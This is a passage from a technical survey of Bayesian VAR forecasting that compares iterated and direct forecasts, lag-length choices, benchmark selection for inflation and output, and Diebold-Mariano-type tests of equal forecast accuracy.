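Direct regressions lose less accuracy from having too few lags at long horizons, but forecasters can also add lags, and the results of Marcellino and colleagues favour doing so. For prices, wages and money twelve months ahead, switching from iterated to direct forecasts with four lags reduced the MSFE by 13 per cent. Keeping the iterated forecasts but using twelve lags reduced it by 20 per cent, and using direct forecasts with twelve lags reduced it by 21 per cent.

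For the other 135 series, neither using twelve lags instead of four nor using direct instead of iterated forecasts improved accuracy. Two years ahead, iterated forecasts with twelve lags had MSFEs 5 per cent higher than those with four. Direct forecasts with four lags were 9 per cent worse than iterated ones, and direct forecasts with twelve lags were 15 per cent worse. Both changes reduced accuracy more at longer horizons.

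Marcellino and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forecast 2,000 random pairs of series with two-variable VARs. When both methods used four lags, direct forecasts had about the same average error as iterated ones at three and six months, and a 9 per cent higher error at 24 months. With twelve lags, the average error of direct forecasts was 2 per cent higher even at three months and, as already reported, 16 per cent higher at 24 months.

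Shrinkage narrows the gap between direct and iterated forecasts, but iterated forecasts remain more accurate. Carriero and colleagues compared the two in the growth-rate version of their 18-variable VAR, using twelve lags and the same prior tightness for both. At horizons shorter than six months, the root mean squared errors of direct forecasts were on average less than 1 per cent higher. At longer horizons the average gap grew to 2.3 per cent, and payrolls, retail sales and housing starts were among the series with the largest differences. Direct forecasting worsened density forecasts more than point forecasts, lowering log scores by 0.06 points on average. The results for Canada, France and Britain also gave no reason to prefer direct forecasts.

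Direct forecasts helped the seven-variable VAR relative to the 18-variable one. At longer horizons, the smaller model was slightly more accurate for many series, which it was not when forecasts were iterated. Carriero and colleagues took this as a sign that the small model leaves out something important, since direct forecasts should do best in that situation.

Point forecasts from a Bayesian VAR don't require much simulation, although many forecasters choose direct regressions to avoid it. Strictly, the forecaster should draw many sets of coefficients, iterate the model forward with each set and average the results. The shortcut is to iterate once with the average coefficients. Suppose a one-variable model has a coefficient of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The shortcut predicts that 0.90¹², or 0.282, of an initial deviation from the mean will remain after twelve months, while averaging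 over the draws gives about 0.292. Carriero and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two methods for the United States, and for the other three countries the errors always differed by less than 1 per cent. The shortcut gives only the point forecast, not the whole density.

### Different lag lengths for different variables

If inflation needs a year of monthly lags and output needs only a few, no single lag length suits both. In *Macroeconomic Modeling with Asymmetric Vector Autoregressions*, Keating studied VARs in which each variable has its own number of lags. A three-variable monthly VAR has 37 coefficients per equation with twelve lags of every variable, but only 21 with twelve lags of inflation and four of each of the other two. Keating found that the standard errors were often smaller than in an ordinary VAR, which suggests more precise estimates but does not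 show that the forecasts are better.

Larger systems again have too many possible combinations to try them all, and a search over many models is likely to find some that fit the past by chance. *Bayesian Averaging of Classical Estimates in Asymmetric Vector Autoregressive (AVAR) Models* applies averaging to this class of model, so the forecaster does not have to rely on a single model.

Variable selection priors like Korobilis's go further and can remove individual lags. One of Koop's comparisons shows whether this helps once a Minnesota prior is in place. He started with the conjugate Minnesota prior and let the model shrink any individual lag of any variable ten times as hard, in all equations at once. With 20 variables and all past data, the relative MSFEs were:

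| Forecast | Minnesota prior | Minnesota prior plus selection |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 1 quarter ahead | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Consumer prices, 1 quarter | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 quarter | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Output, 4 quarters ahead | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Consumer prices, 4 quarters | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Federal funds rate, 4 quarters | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Letting individual lags drop out of a VAR that already shrinks their coefficients made almost no difference to forecast accuracy one quarter ahead and reduced it four quarters ahead, though in the 40-variable system it improved the four-quarter forecasts of consumer prices and the federal funds rate. These results show no dependable gain from this kind of lag selection.

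### Averaging over lag lengths

A forecaster who is unsure about the lag length can keep several models and combine their forecasts. Gruber and Kastner did this with 30 models, made up of six priors with one to five lags each. All the models started with equal weights. After each quarter, the new weight of model i was proportional to

(old weight of model i)⁰·⁹⁹ × density that model i gave to the outcome

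The power of 0.99 gradually discounts old performance, so a model that did badly in the 1980s can recover later.

Small differences in accuracy soon lead to very unequal weights. Suppose two models start with equal weights and one scores 0.12 points higher every quarter, as four lags did against two under the fixed Minnesota prior, assuming 161 forecasts. The higher-scoring model's weight is about three times the other's after ten quarters and about fifty times after forty.

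In the actual exercise, the lag length with the most weight kept changing. Until the end of the 2000s, the largest weights moved between the Minnesota prior with estimated shrinkage (two, four or five lags) and the grouped horseshoe (three or four lags). From 2010 to 2015, the grouped R2D2 prior with two lags received almost all the weight, but by the end of the sample it shared the weight equally with the four-lag horseshoe. The cumulative score of the combination was almost never below that of any single model. Because the priors changed along with the lag lengths, the exercise does not show how much of the combination's benefit came from averaging over lags alone.

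### Recent work, and why impulse responses differ

Some recent studies still choose the lag length without considering the prior. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports BIC values for VARs with one to twelve lags at regular intervals through the data. BIC was always lowest with one lag for the United States and Switzerland, and mostly so for the euro area. In the earliest euro area samples, it was lowest for much longer models because these had more parameters than observations, and BIC is unreliable in that case. The study then uses one lag in all its Bayesian VARs, including those with a Minnesota prior.

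BIC is a questionable way to choose lags for a model with shrinkage. It applies its full penalty to every coefficient, even though a Minnesota prior shrinks most coefficients on distant lags so strongly that they add little estimation error. In Gruber and Kastner's data, one lag was the worst choice under both Minnesota priors. The inflation study does not compare the accuracy of different lag lengths, so it doesn't show whether the same is true there.

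González-Casasús and Schorfheide choose the lag length, the amount of shrinkage and the forecasting method (iterated or direct) together. For each combination, they estimate the expected squared forecast error at the horizon of interest, allowing for the possibility that the VAR is slightly wrong. In simulated economies based on the medium and large VARs of Giannone and colleagues, adjusting the shrinkage narrowed the differences in accuracy between lag lengths. The ranking of lag lengths could also be quite different with and without shrinkage. This matches the contrast between Koop's factor models and the Bayesian VARs.

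In their simulations, when the VAR was correct, their method was only slightly less accurate than choosing the lag length and shrinkage by marginal likelihood and iterating, and it was substantially more accurate when the VAR was wrong. The method can still pick the wrong combination, because its estimate of the expected error remains noisy however long the sample is.

They also developed a criterion for impulse responses. When they applied both criteria to 1,000 seven-variable VARs built from FRED-QD, the selections were quite different, and they advise against using a forecasting criterion to set up a model for impulse responses.

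An extra lag reduces accuracy less in impulse-response estimates than in forecasts. In a model with n variables, each extra lag adds n estimated coefficients to every equation. A forecast multiplies each coefficient by a recent data value, so each extra lag adds n error terms to each equation's forecast. The response of the n variables to n shocks after h periods is an n × n matrix regardless of the number of lags. For local projections, which estimate each response with its own direct regression, extra lags can also remove the main bias that arises when the model is slightly wrong.

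Too few lags can do even more harm when a researcher uses the lags to work out which variable affects which. *Graphical identification of structural vector autoregressions through lag exclusions* (2026) uses the absence of certain lagged effects to determine the direction of some effects within the same period, and concludes that too few lags are far more harmful for this purpose than slightly too many.

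## What should a VAR forecast be compared with?

Most of the lag-length comparisons are between VARs. They help a forecaster choose a VAR, but they don't show whether any VAR is more accurate than a much simpler forecast or professional economists' published forecasts.

Suppose GDP grew at an annual rate of 4 per cent last quarter, its average growth rate is 3 per cent, and 30 per cent of any gap between growth and its average carries over to the next quarter. The common benchmarks then work as follows:

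| Benchmark | Forecast of next quarter's growth | What a more accurate VAR shows |
|---|---|---|
| No change in GDP | 0 | Very little, since GDP usually grows |
| No change in growth | 4.0 | The latest growth rate is too noisy to extrapolate |
| Historical mean of growth | 3.0 | Growth is partly predictable |
| One-variable autoregression | 3 + 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 3.3 | Other variables help, or the VAR handles past growth better |
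| Small VAR without a prior | Least squares on a few series | More variables or shrinkage help |
| Factor model | Regression on a few summaries of many series | The VAR makes better use of a large dataset |
| Minnesota-prior VAR | Standard prior, same series as the new model | The new feature itself helps |
| Professional or central-bank forecast | As published | The VAR could improve on what decision-makers already have |

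For the logarithm of GDP, a random walk with drift gives the same growth forecast as the historical mean. For an interest rate, the random walk and the historical mean can give very different forecasts. If the rate is now 5 per cent, has averaged 3 per cent and has no drift, the random walk forecasts 5 per cent and the mean forecasts 3 per cent.

A benchmark that sounds demanding can be easy to beat if the forecaster sets it up badly. A factor model did not forecast best in any of Koop's 24 comparisons (three series, two horizons, two ways of choosing the sample and two accuracy measures), but how far it fell short varied widely. For output one quarter ahead, the 20-variable VAR with the conjugate Minnesota prior had an MSFE 14 per cent below that of the one-lag factor model on all past data, and 81 per cent below that of the overfitted four-lag version on ten-year windows.

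### How the benchmark determines the apparent gain

Let growth follow a one-variable autoregression with one lag:

gₜ₊₁ = μ + φ(gₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁

where μ is average growth, φ measures persistence and the shock ε has variance σ². Nobody can forecast the shock, so the best possible MSFE is σ². The variance of growth is σ²/(1 − φ²), which is also the MSFE of the historical mean. The no-change forecast has the error gₜ₊₁ − gₜ, with variance

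2(1 − φ) × σ²/(1 − φ²) = 2σ²/(1 + φ)

Suppose a variable follows a stationary AR(1) with coefficient φ and innovation variance σ². The best one-step forecast then has a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of σ², and the no-change forecast has an MSFE of 2σ²/(1 + φ). The MSFE of the best forecast relative to no change is therefore (1 + φ)/2. For the historical mean, the ratio is 1/[2(1 − φ)].

| φ | Best forecast relative to no change | Mean relative to no change | Best forecast relative to mean |
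|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5.00 | 0.19 |

When φ is zero, growth is unpredictable, but the mean still has half the MSFE of the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast repeats last quarter's growth rate, including its shock, so its error contains two shocks instead of one. The mean is the stronger benchmark when φ is below 0.5, and the no-change forecast is stronger when φ is above 0.5.

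Differencing a series once too often makes the no-change benchmark even weaker. Suppose inflation is a constant plus white noise εₜ with variance σ², and the forecaster models the change in inflation, εₜ − εₜ₋₁. The no-change benchmark then repeats the latest change, so its error is εₜ₊₁ − 2εₜ + εₜ₋₁, with variance 6σ². A forecast of zero change in inflation, which is the mean of the differenced series, has an MSFE of 2σ², or 1/3 of the benchmark's. The best forecast predicts that inflation will return to its average and has an MSFE of σ², or 1/6 of the benchmark's.

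This arithmetic helps to interpret Koop's results. When estimated on all past data, his VARs with the conjugate Minnesota prior had one-quarter-ahead relative MSFEs of 0.51 to 0.65 for output and 0.30 to 0.35 for consumer prices. The working paper does not define the random walk in the denominator or specify whether it applies to the original series or to the differenced series in the VAR. The results for prices suggest that it applies to the differenced series.

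Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, estimated that the quarterly change in consumer price inflation is roughly

this quarter's shock − θ × last quarter's shock

with θ at 0.30 for 1960 to 1983 and 0.70 for 1984 to 2004. Combining the two sets of estimates for 1970 to 2004 gives the approximate ratios that simple forecasts would have had:

| Forecast one quarter ahead | If the random walk repeats the latest change in inflation | If it repeats the latest inflation rate |
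|---|---|---|
| Inflation stays the same | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Best forecast from past inflation alone | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Koop's benchmark probably repeated the latest change in inflation, not the latest inflation rate. If it had repeated the latest rate, the three-variable VAR would have removed about 65 per cent of the benchmark's squared error, which is hard to believe when the best one-variable forecast removes only 21 per cent. If it repeated the latest change, the VARs performed about as well as one would expect. Readers could check this inference against the files that Koop (2013) deposited as *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARS (replication data)*.

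If the inference is right, the low ratios for consumer prices are weak evidence that the VARs forecast well. A forecast that inflation would stay the same would have had a ratio of 0.36, against 0.35 for the three-variable VAR. For output, an autoregression with φ at 0.3, a plausible value for American GDP growth in these decades, would have had a ratio of about 0.65. The three-variable VAR only matched this. The 20- and 40-variable VARs did better, with MSFEs about 15 and 22 per cent lower than the autoregression's, but these gains are much smaller than their 44 and 49 per cent gains over the random walk.

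Four quarters ahead, VARs do less well against the historical mean, and many of Koop's may have been less accurate than it. The autocorrelation of growth rates over four quarters is usually small. The historical mean has a ratio of 0.50 if that autocorrelation is zero and 0.56 if it is 0.1. With all past data, Koop's VARs had ratios of 0.54 to 0.89 for output, 0.53 to 0.88 for the federal funds rate and 0.47 to 0.77 for consumer prices.

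### Simple inflation forecasts that are hard to beat

The best-known naive forecast of inflation, used in Atkeson and Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), is that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. If the last four quarterly rates were 2, 3, 2 and 5 per cent, this gives 3 per cent, whereas repeating the latest quarter would give 5. Atkeson and Ohanian compared this forecast with Phillips curves, which predict inflation from unemployment or another measure of economic activity, and with the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Over the previous 15 years, none of these alternatives was more accurate than the naive forecast, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip.

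Stock and Watson's survey of later work, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, reports that Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 combinations of price index, predictor and lags for 1984 to 1999. The root mean squared errors were 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive forecast, or relative MSFEs of 0.98 to 3.76. Earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions, partly because their benchmark was an autoregression, which was less accurate than the naive forecast in those years.

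The result does not hold in every period. The survey cites work by Sims showing that the naive forecast did poorly from 1979 to 1983. Stock and Watson's 2007 model offers an explanation. It splits inflation into a trend and temporary noise:

inflationₜ = trendₜ + temporary shockₜ

trendₜ = trendₜ₋₁ + permanent shockₜ

The variances of both shocks can change gradually, because the logarithm of each follows a random walk. The forecast at every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. If the variances were constant, that estimate would be a weighted average of past inflation, with a weight of (1 − θ)θʲ on inflation j quarters before the latest quarter. With θ at 0.25, the last four quarters have weights of 75, 19, 5 and 1 per cent. With θ at 0.65, they have weights of 35, 23, 15 and 10 per cent, much closer to the 25 per cent that Atkeson and Ohanian give each quarter.

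Permanent shocks to inflation had a standard deviation of nearly 1.5 percentage points from the 1970s to 1983, but less than 0.2 by the early 2000s. The size of temporary shocks changed little. Averaging over a year removes noise when the trend hardly moves, but when the trend moves a lot, the average is out of date and the latest quarter is informative. The naive forecast, which uses the past year's average, did well after 1984 because it happened to suit the way inflation behaved in those years.

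The table shows how the ranking changed for the GDP price index. Each figure is an MSFE relative to an autoregression with its lag length chosen by AIC:

| Forecast | 1970–83, 1 quarter | 1970–83, 4 quarters | 1970–83, 8 quarters | 1984–2004, 1 quarter | 1984–2004, 4 quarters | 1984–2004, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past year's inflation | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
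| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| Trend with changing volatility | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Moving average, ten-year window | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

In the earlier period, the Phillips curve's MSFE four quarters ahead was 12 per cent lower than the autoregression's but 7 per cent higher than the trend model's. It appeared successful at that horizon because it was compared with a weak autoregression, which the trend model beat without using unemployment data. At eight quarters, however, the Phillips curve was more accurate than both.

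The trend model has a small advantage because Stock and Watson looked at the full dataset before setting the parameter that controls how fast its variances change. The moving-average model in the last row, which uses the formula with θ estimated only on the ten years before each forecast, does nearly as well. Stock and Watson think it unwise to rely on a benchmark with fixed parameters, since the behaviour of inflation may change again. The differences are imprecisely estimated, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.20 for most of the one-variable models four quarters ahead.

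VARs have had the same difficulty. According to Stock and Watson's survey, Canova found that neither three-variable VARs nor Bayesian VARs improved on Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast of American inflation for 1996 to 2000, at four or eight quarters. For core consumer inflation from 1995 to 2007, Diron and Mojon found that a fixed forecast of 2 per cent was more accurate eight quarters ahead than both the naive forecast and an autoregression. They chose 2 per cent with hindsight, though, because the United States had no explicit inflation target then.

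### Predictability before and after 1985

The problem extends beyond inflation. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, forecast nine monthly American series from a dataset of 131, at horizons of 1 to 12 months. They estimated every model on the latest ten years of data. Their benchmark was a random walk with drift, applied to the level of activity, unemployment, interest rates and annual inflation. They tested a one-variable autoregression, the same model with added factors, and an average of 130 forecasts, each from an autoregression with one extra variable.

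The table gives relative MSFEs for forecasts twelve months ahead. The first figure in each cell is for 1971 to 1984 and the second is for 1985 to 2002.

| Series | Autoregression | With factors | Average of 130 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.87, 1.22 | 0.44, 1.32 | 0.64, 1.16 |
| Industrial production | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.43, 1.22 | 0.72, 0.97 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.56, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.89 |
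| Employment | 0.82, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.69, 0.56 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 1.27, 1.04 | 0.93, 1.34 | 1.14, 1.06 |

The factor model, which used the most information, lost the most accuracy relative to the benchmark. For inflation, its MSFE went from less than half the benchmark's to about a third higher than the benchmark's. Employment remained predictable throughout, and the autoregression's forecasts of it improved relative to the benchmark.

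An average over the whole period can hide differences between subperiods. The factor model's relative MSFE for inflation was 0.60 from 1970 to 2003, but that figure depends mostly on the years before 1985. The benchmark's own MSFE was 9.43 before 1985 and 1.57 afterwards, so the earlier years account for about 82 per cent of its total squared error even though they contain fewer months. Koop's comparison, which covers 1970 to 2008, has the same weakness.

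D'Agostino and colleagues investigated why predictability fell by fitting a VAR to the factors and each target series in each period, then simulating economies that combined one period's coefficients with the other's shock variances. For consumer prices, the relative MSFE was 0.42 when both coefficients and variances came from the early period and 1.03 when both came from the late period. Early coefficients with late variances gave 0.49, and late coefficients with early variances gave 0.90. The fall therefore came mainly from changes in the relations between variables, which a VAR uses to forecast, rather than from smaller shocks.

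The interest-rate results also give a clue to which random walk Koop used as a benchmark, which the paper doesn't define. Over the full period, no method reduced the benchmark's MSFE for the Treasury bill rate by more than 7 per cent at any horizon. Koop's 20-variable VAR had an MSFE ratio of 0.51 for the federal funds rate one quarter ahead, which would be remarkable if the benchmark predicted an unchanged interest rate, but not if it repeated the latest change.

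### Professional and central-bank forecasts

The most demanding practical benchmark is a forecast that somebody made at the time. For the United States, researchers mainly use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects private forecasts each quarter, and the Greenbook, which contained the forecasts Federal Reserve staff prepared for policy meetings. The Federal Reserve releases these staff forecasts after about five years.

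D'Agostino and colleagues compared both with averages over the previous ten years, calculated from the data available at the time. The relative MSFEs were:

| Forecast | Greenbook, 1975–84 | Survey, 1975–84 | Greenbook, 1985–99 | Survey, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Inflation, four-quarter horizon | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Output growth, current quarter | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
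| Output growth, four-quarter horizon | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The four-quarter horizon includes the current quarter. Professional judgement also lost much of its advantage after 1985, particularly for inflation.

In *Forecasting Inflation*, however, Faust and Wright (2013) tested a large set of methods and found that professionals' judgemental survey forecasts outperformed models, often by a wide margin. A very simple rule, which moves smoothly from the survey's estimate of current-quarter inflation to its long-run forecast, did about as well as the surveys. If the survey figures are 4 per cent now and 2 per cent in the long run, a straight-line path over eight quarters gives a forecast of 3 per cent four quarters ahead. If a VAR forecasts less accurately than this rule, its starting point or long-run level is probably wrong.

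Stock and Watson's literature review reports a similar result from Ang, Bekaert and Wei. Survey forecasts nearly always had smaller errors than their best one-variable model from 1985 to 2002, perhaps because people notice changes in the economy before a regression's estimates reflect them. These findings don't strictly contradict D'Agostino and colleagues' results, because a survey can outperform most models and still be less accurate than a good naive forecast. The studies also differ in their dates and inflation measures.

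Part of the professionals' advantage comes from having more recent data. The survey takes place in the middle of the second month of each quarter. In mid-May, a quarterly VAR uses data up to March, while the respondents may already have prices and employment for April and can see May's interest rates and oil prices.

One month can matter a great deal. Quarterly inflation compares the average price level in April, May and June with the average in January, February and March. In terms of monthly price changes, it equals

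(February + 2 × March + 3 × April + 2 × May + June)/3

April has the largest weight because a price rise in April affects all three months of the new quarter and none of the old one. If monthly changes are independent and equally variable, a forecast made with data up to March has an error variance of (9 + 4 + 1)/9, or 14/9, times the monthly variance. Knowing April's change reduces this to 5/9, a fall of 64 per cent. A survey can therefore look much better than a VAR for the current quarter just because its respondents have seen April's data.

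The comparison is fairer if the VAR uses the same data as the forecast it is compared with. *Real time forecasting and scenario analysis using large mixed frequency Bayesian VAR* describes one way to do this, which is to stack the monthly observations within each quarter as separate series. When April's figure arrives, the forecaster fixes that value and uses the usual formulas for conditional forecasts to predict the rest of the quarter and beyond. This makes the system larger, since each monthly variable becomes three series.

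Another approach is to combine the survey with the VAR. Tallman and Zaman (2018), in *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy*, adjust a VAR's forecasts to match the survey for the current quarter and the long run. Their method, entropic tilting, reweights the VAR's simulated paths so that their average equals the survey value, while otherwise changing the distribution as little as possible. If the VAR's density for inflation is normal with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the survey forecast is 2.5, tilting moves the mean to 2.5 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. Tilting also shifts the forecasts of variables correlated with inflation.

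In *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, Ganics and Odendahl (2019) used this method and a related one to add one- and two-year-ahead expectations from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters to a plain Bayesian VAR. This significantly improved both the point and density forecasts, so the survey must contain useful information that the VAR lacks.

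Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues compared and combined the same European survey with many Bayesian VARs, using data as they stood at the time. The survey's point forecasts of inflation and GDP growth were good, but its density forecasts scored poorly for every variable and horizon. A VAR is therefore most likely to help with density forecasts, which a comparison of mean squared errors alone does not evaluate.

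Revised data also give a VAR an unfair advantage over the professionals, who had only the early figures. Pfarrhofer (2024), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, ran VARs of different sizes and specifications on monthly vintages for the United States and the euro area. The VARs ranked differently in real-time tests than in conventional ones. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) notes that revisions cause serious difficulties for GDP growth but far fewer for inflation.

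### Choosing a set of benchmarks

The main argument for a weak benchmark is that it makes results from different studies easier to compare. A no-change forecast has no coefficients, prior or lag length, so two researchers with the same data will calculate the same one. If one VAR has a relative MSFE of 0.80 and another has 0.70 against the same no-change forecast, the second VAR's MSFE is 12.5 per cent lower, even if the researchers never compared the two directly.

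The comparison works only if the series, transformation, horizon, dates and data vintage also match. A VAR with an MSFE of 1.5 for consumer price inflation would have a ratio of 0.16 against D'Agostino and colleagues' benchmark before 1985 and 0.96 afterwards. Stock and Watson write in their survey that results on inflation are so hard to compare across papers because the samples, price indexes and benchmarks differ. Publishing the benchmark's MSFE along with the ratios would solve part of the problem, because readers could then convert the results to another benchmark.

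The reason to use a strong benchmark is that a weak one can make a useless model look good. In the example with φ at zero, a forecaster could report a 50 per cent gain over the no-change forecast for an unpredictable series. *Forecasting for monetary policy* notes that naive forecasts are often hard to outperform consistently because they are robust and less prone to overfitting, but this applies only to a naive forecast that suits the series.

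A sensible set of benchmarks therefore starts with the right naive forecast for each variable: the historical mean for output growth, no change for interest rates, and the past year's average for inflation a year ahead. The researcher should write out each formula, since "random walk" can mean several different forecasts. The set also needs a good one-variable model to test whether the other variables in the VAR help. An autoregression is usually enough for output, but inflation needs a model that adapts, such as the moving-average model on a ten-year window.

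If a paper proposes a new prior or a new treatment of volatility, the most informative comparison is with an ordinary Minnesota-prior VAR that has the same variables, lags and data. Koop and Korobilis's comparisons with restricted versions of their own model serve this purpose. If the claim is about using many series, the comparison should also include a factor model with a short lag length or some shrinkage. If the claim is that the VAR would help a central bank or a business, the comparison should also include published forecasts, and the VAR should use only the data available on the day the forecasters answered.

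Researchers should report results separately for stable and turbulent periods, since a few bad years can dominate an average. They should also fix the full set of comparisons before seeing the results, because with eight benchmarks, four horizons and several variables, almost any VAR will beat the benchmark in at least one.

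## When is one forecast reliably better than another?

A VAR with a relative MSFE of 0.80 was more accurate than its benchmark over the test period, but a few lucky quarters may explain the gap. A test of equal accuracy estimates how often a gap that large would arise by chance if the two forecasts were equally good. The usual test is the one Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, or a variant of it.

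### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test uses the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each period. For squared errors this is

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

where e₁ₜ is the benchmark's error and e₂ₜ the VAR's, so positive values favour the VAR. The null hypothesis is that dₜ is zero on average. In the version that Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe, the statistic is the average difference d̄ divided by its standard error:

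DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/N),  ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

N is the number of forecasts, h is the horizon, γ̂₀ is the variance of dₜ, and γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between dₜ and its value j periods earlier. With many forecasts, a test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The formula includes covariances because multi-step forecasts overlap. Two four-quarter forecasts made one quarter apart are both affected by unpredictable shocks in the same three quarters, so one bad year produces several large errors in a row. Forecasts made four quarters apart have no such overlap, so the sum stops at lag h − 1.

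Suppose the benchmark has an MSFE of 5.0 and the VAR 4.0 over 40 forecasts, each made four quarters ahead, so the average difference is 1.0. Let the variance of dₜ be 4.0 and its covariances 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. Ignoring the overlap gives a standard error of √(4/40) = 0.32 and a statistic of 3.16. Including the covariances gives an ω̂² of 12, a standard error of 0.55 and a statistic of 1.83.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction for small samples. It multiplies the statistic by

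√[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N]

and takes critical values from a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example the factor is 0.91, which reduces the statistic to 1.67. The p-value is 0.2 per cent without the covariances, 7 per cent with them and 10 per cent after the correction. Ten years of forecasts with a 20 per cent lower MSFE are therefore only weak evidence that the VAR is better.

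The correction doesn't fully solve the problem at long horizons. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, simulated inflation forecasts eight quarters ahead from two equally accurate models. With 80 forecasts, a test that should reject equal accuracy 10 per cent of the time rejected it 14.2 per cent of the time without the correction and 12.2 per cent with it. With 20 forecasts, the uncorrected rate was 21.6 per cent.

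The estimate ω̂² can be negative, and the statistic then cannot be computed. In the simulations of Harvey and colleagues, this happened about 20 per cent of the time with 16 six-step forecasts and over 40 per cent of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested rejecting equal accuracy in such cases, but doing so raised the false rejection rate of a 10 per cent test to almost 50 per cent. For horizons beyond one step, Harvey and colleagues prefer a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses larger critical values and a variance estimate that cannot be negative. The test is less able to detect real differences one step ahead, where the corrected Diebold-Mariano test works well.

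### When the VAR contains the benchmark

A VAR nests a one-variable autoregression, because a VAR equation becomes an autoregression when the coefficients on all the other variables are zero. If those coefficients really are zero, the two models' forecasts differ only because of estimation error, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic no longer follows a normal distribution.

The VAR is also likely to have the higher MSFE in this case. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show why by rewriting the loss difference as

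e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ² = −2e₁ₜ(f₁ₜ − f₂ₜ) − (f₁ₜ − f₂ₜ)²

where f₁ₜ and f₂ₜ are the two forecasts. If the extra variables are useless, the first term averages about zero, but the second is never positive. In 48 sets of one-step simulations, the ordinary test at the 10 per cent level typically rejected less than 1 per cent of the time. Clark and West therefore add the average squared gap between the forecasts back to d̄ before calculating the t-statistic, which raised the typical rejection rate to about 8 per cent.

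With this adjustment, the test can reject in favour of the VAR even when the VAR forecast less accurately. If the autoregression has an MSFE of 4.00, the VAR 4.10 and the average squared gap is 0.30, the adjusted difference is 4.00 − (4.10 − 0.30) = 0.20, in the VAR's favour. Such a rejection suggests that the extra variables help to predict the series, but the forecaster may not have enough data to benefit from them.

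Clark and McCracken (2000), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, derived the distributions that apply to nested models and tabulated critical values. The critical values depend on the number of extra coefficients and on the ratio of forecasts to observations used for estimation. They later developed a bootstrap that obtains critical values by repeating the forecasting exercise on many artificial datasets in which the extra variables are useless. The underlying theory assumes least squares and direct multi-step forecasts, so it does not cover a Bayesian VAR with iterated forecasts.

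Their survey also gives a condition for the larger model to forecast as accurately as the smaller one in practice. For one-step forecasts on a rolling window of R observations, k extra predictors must explain variation equal to roughly k/R of the shock variance. With eight extra predictors and 40 quarters, the threshold is roughly 20 per cent.

Two VARs can also overlap without one nesting the other, for example if one adds money to a common set of variables and the other adds oil prices. If neither addition helps, both reduce to the same model and the same problem arises. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) addresses this by adding a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

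### Comparing forecasting methods as people use them

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) ask which method forecasts better when its estimation error is counted. A method includes the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation window. A VAR with useful extra variables can therefore be exactly as accurate as an autoregression, if estimating the extra coefficients adds as much forecast error as the variables remove.

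The Giacomini-White test keeps the estimation window at a fixed length, so estimation error never disappears as the sample grows. The average loss difference divided by its standard error is then approximately normal, for both nested and Bayesian models. But the theory excludes recursive estimation, which many VAR studies use, and requires many more forecasts than observations in the window. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, the test rejected less often as the ratio of forecasts to window observations rose, contrary to the theory.

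A second version tests whether the better method depends on conditions at the time of the forecast. Suppose a VAR's MSFE is 0.2 higher than the benchmark's in expansions and 1.8 lower in recessions, and recessions make up 10 per cent of the sample. The average difference is zero, so a test of average accuracy cannot detect these differences. The conditional test regresses dₜ on a constant and a recession indicator, and checks whether both coefficients are zero. The indicator must use only what the forecaster knew at the time, which rules out official recession dates published later.

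*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the null hypothesis of this conditional test cannot be true when the models are estimated on a rolling window. The coefficient estimates change with every window, so the expected difference in accuracy between the forecasts changes too. A rejection may therefore be little help in choosing a method.

### Testing log scores

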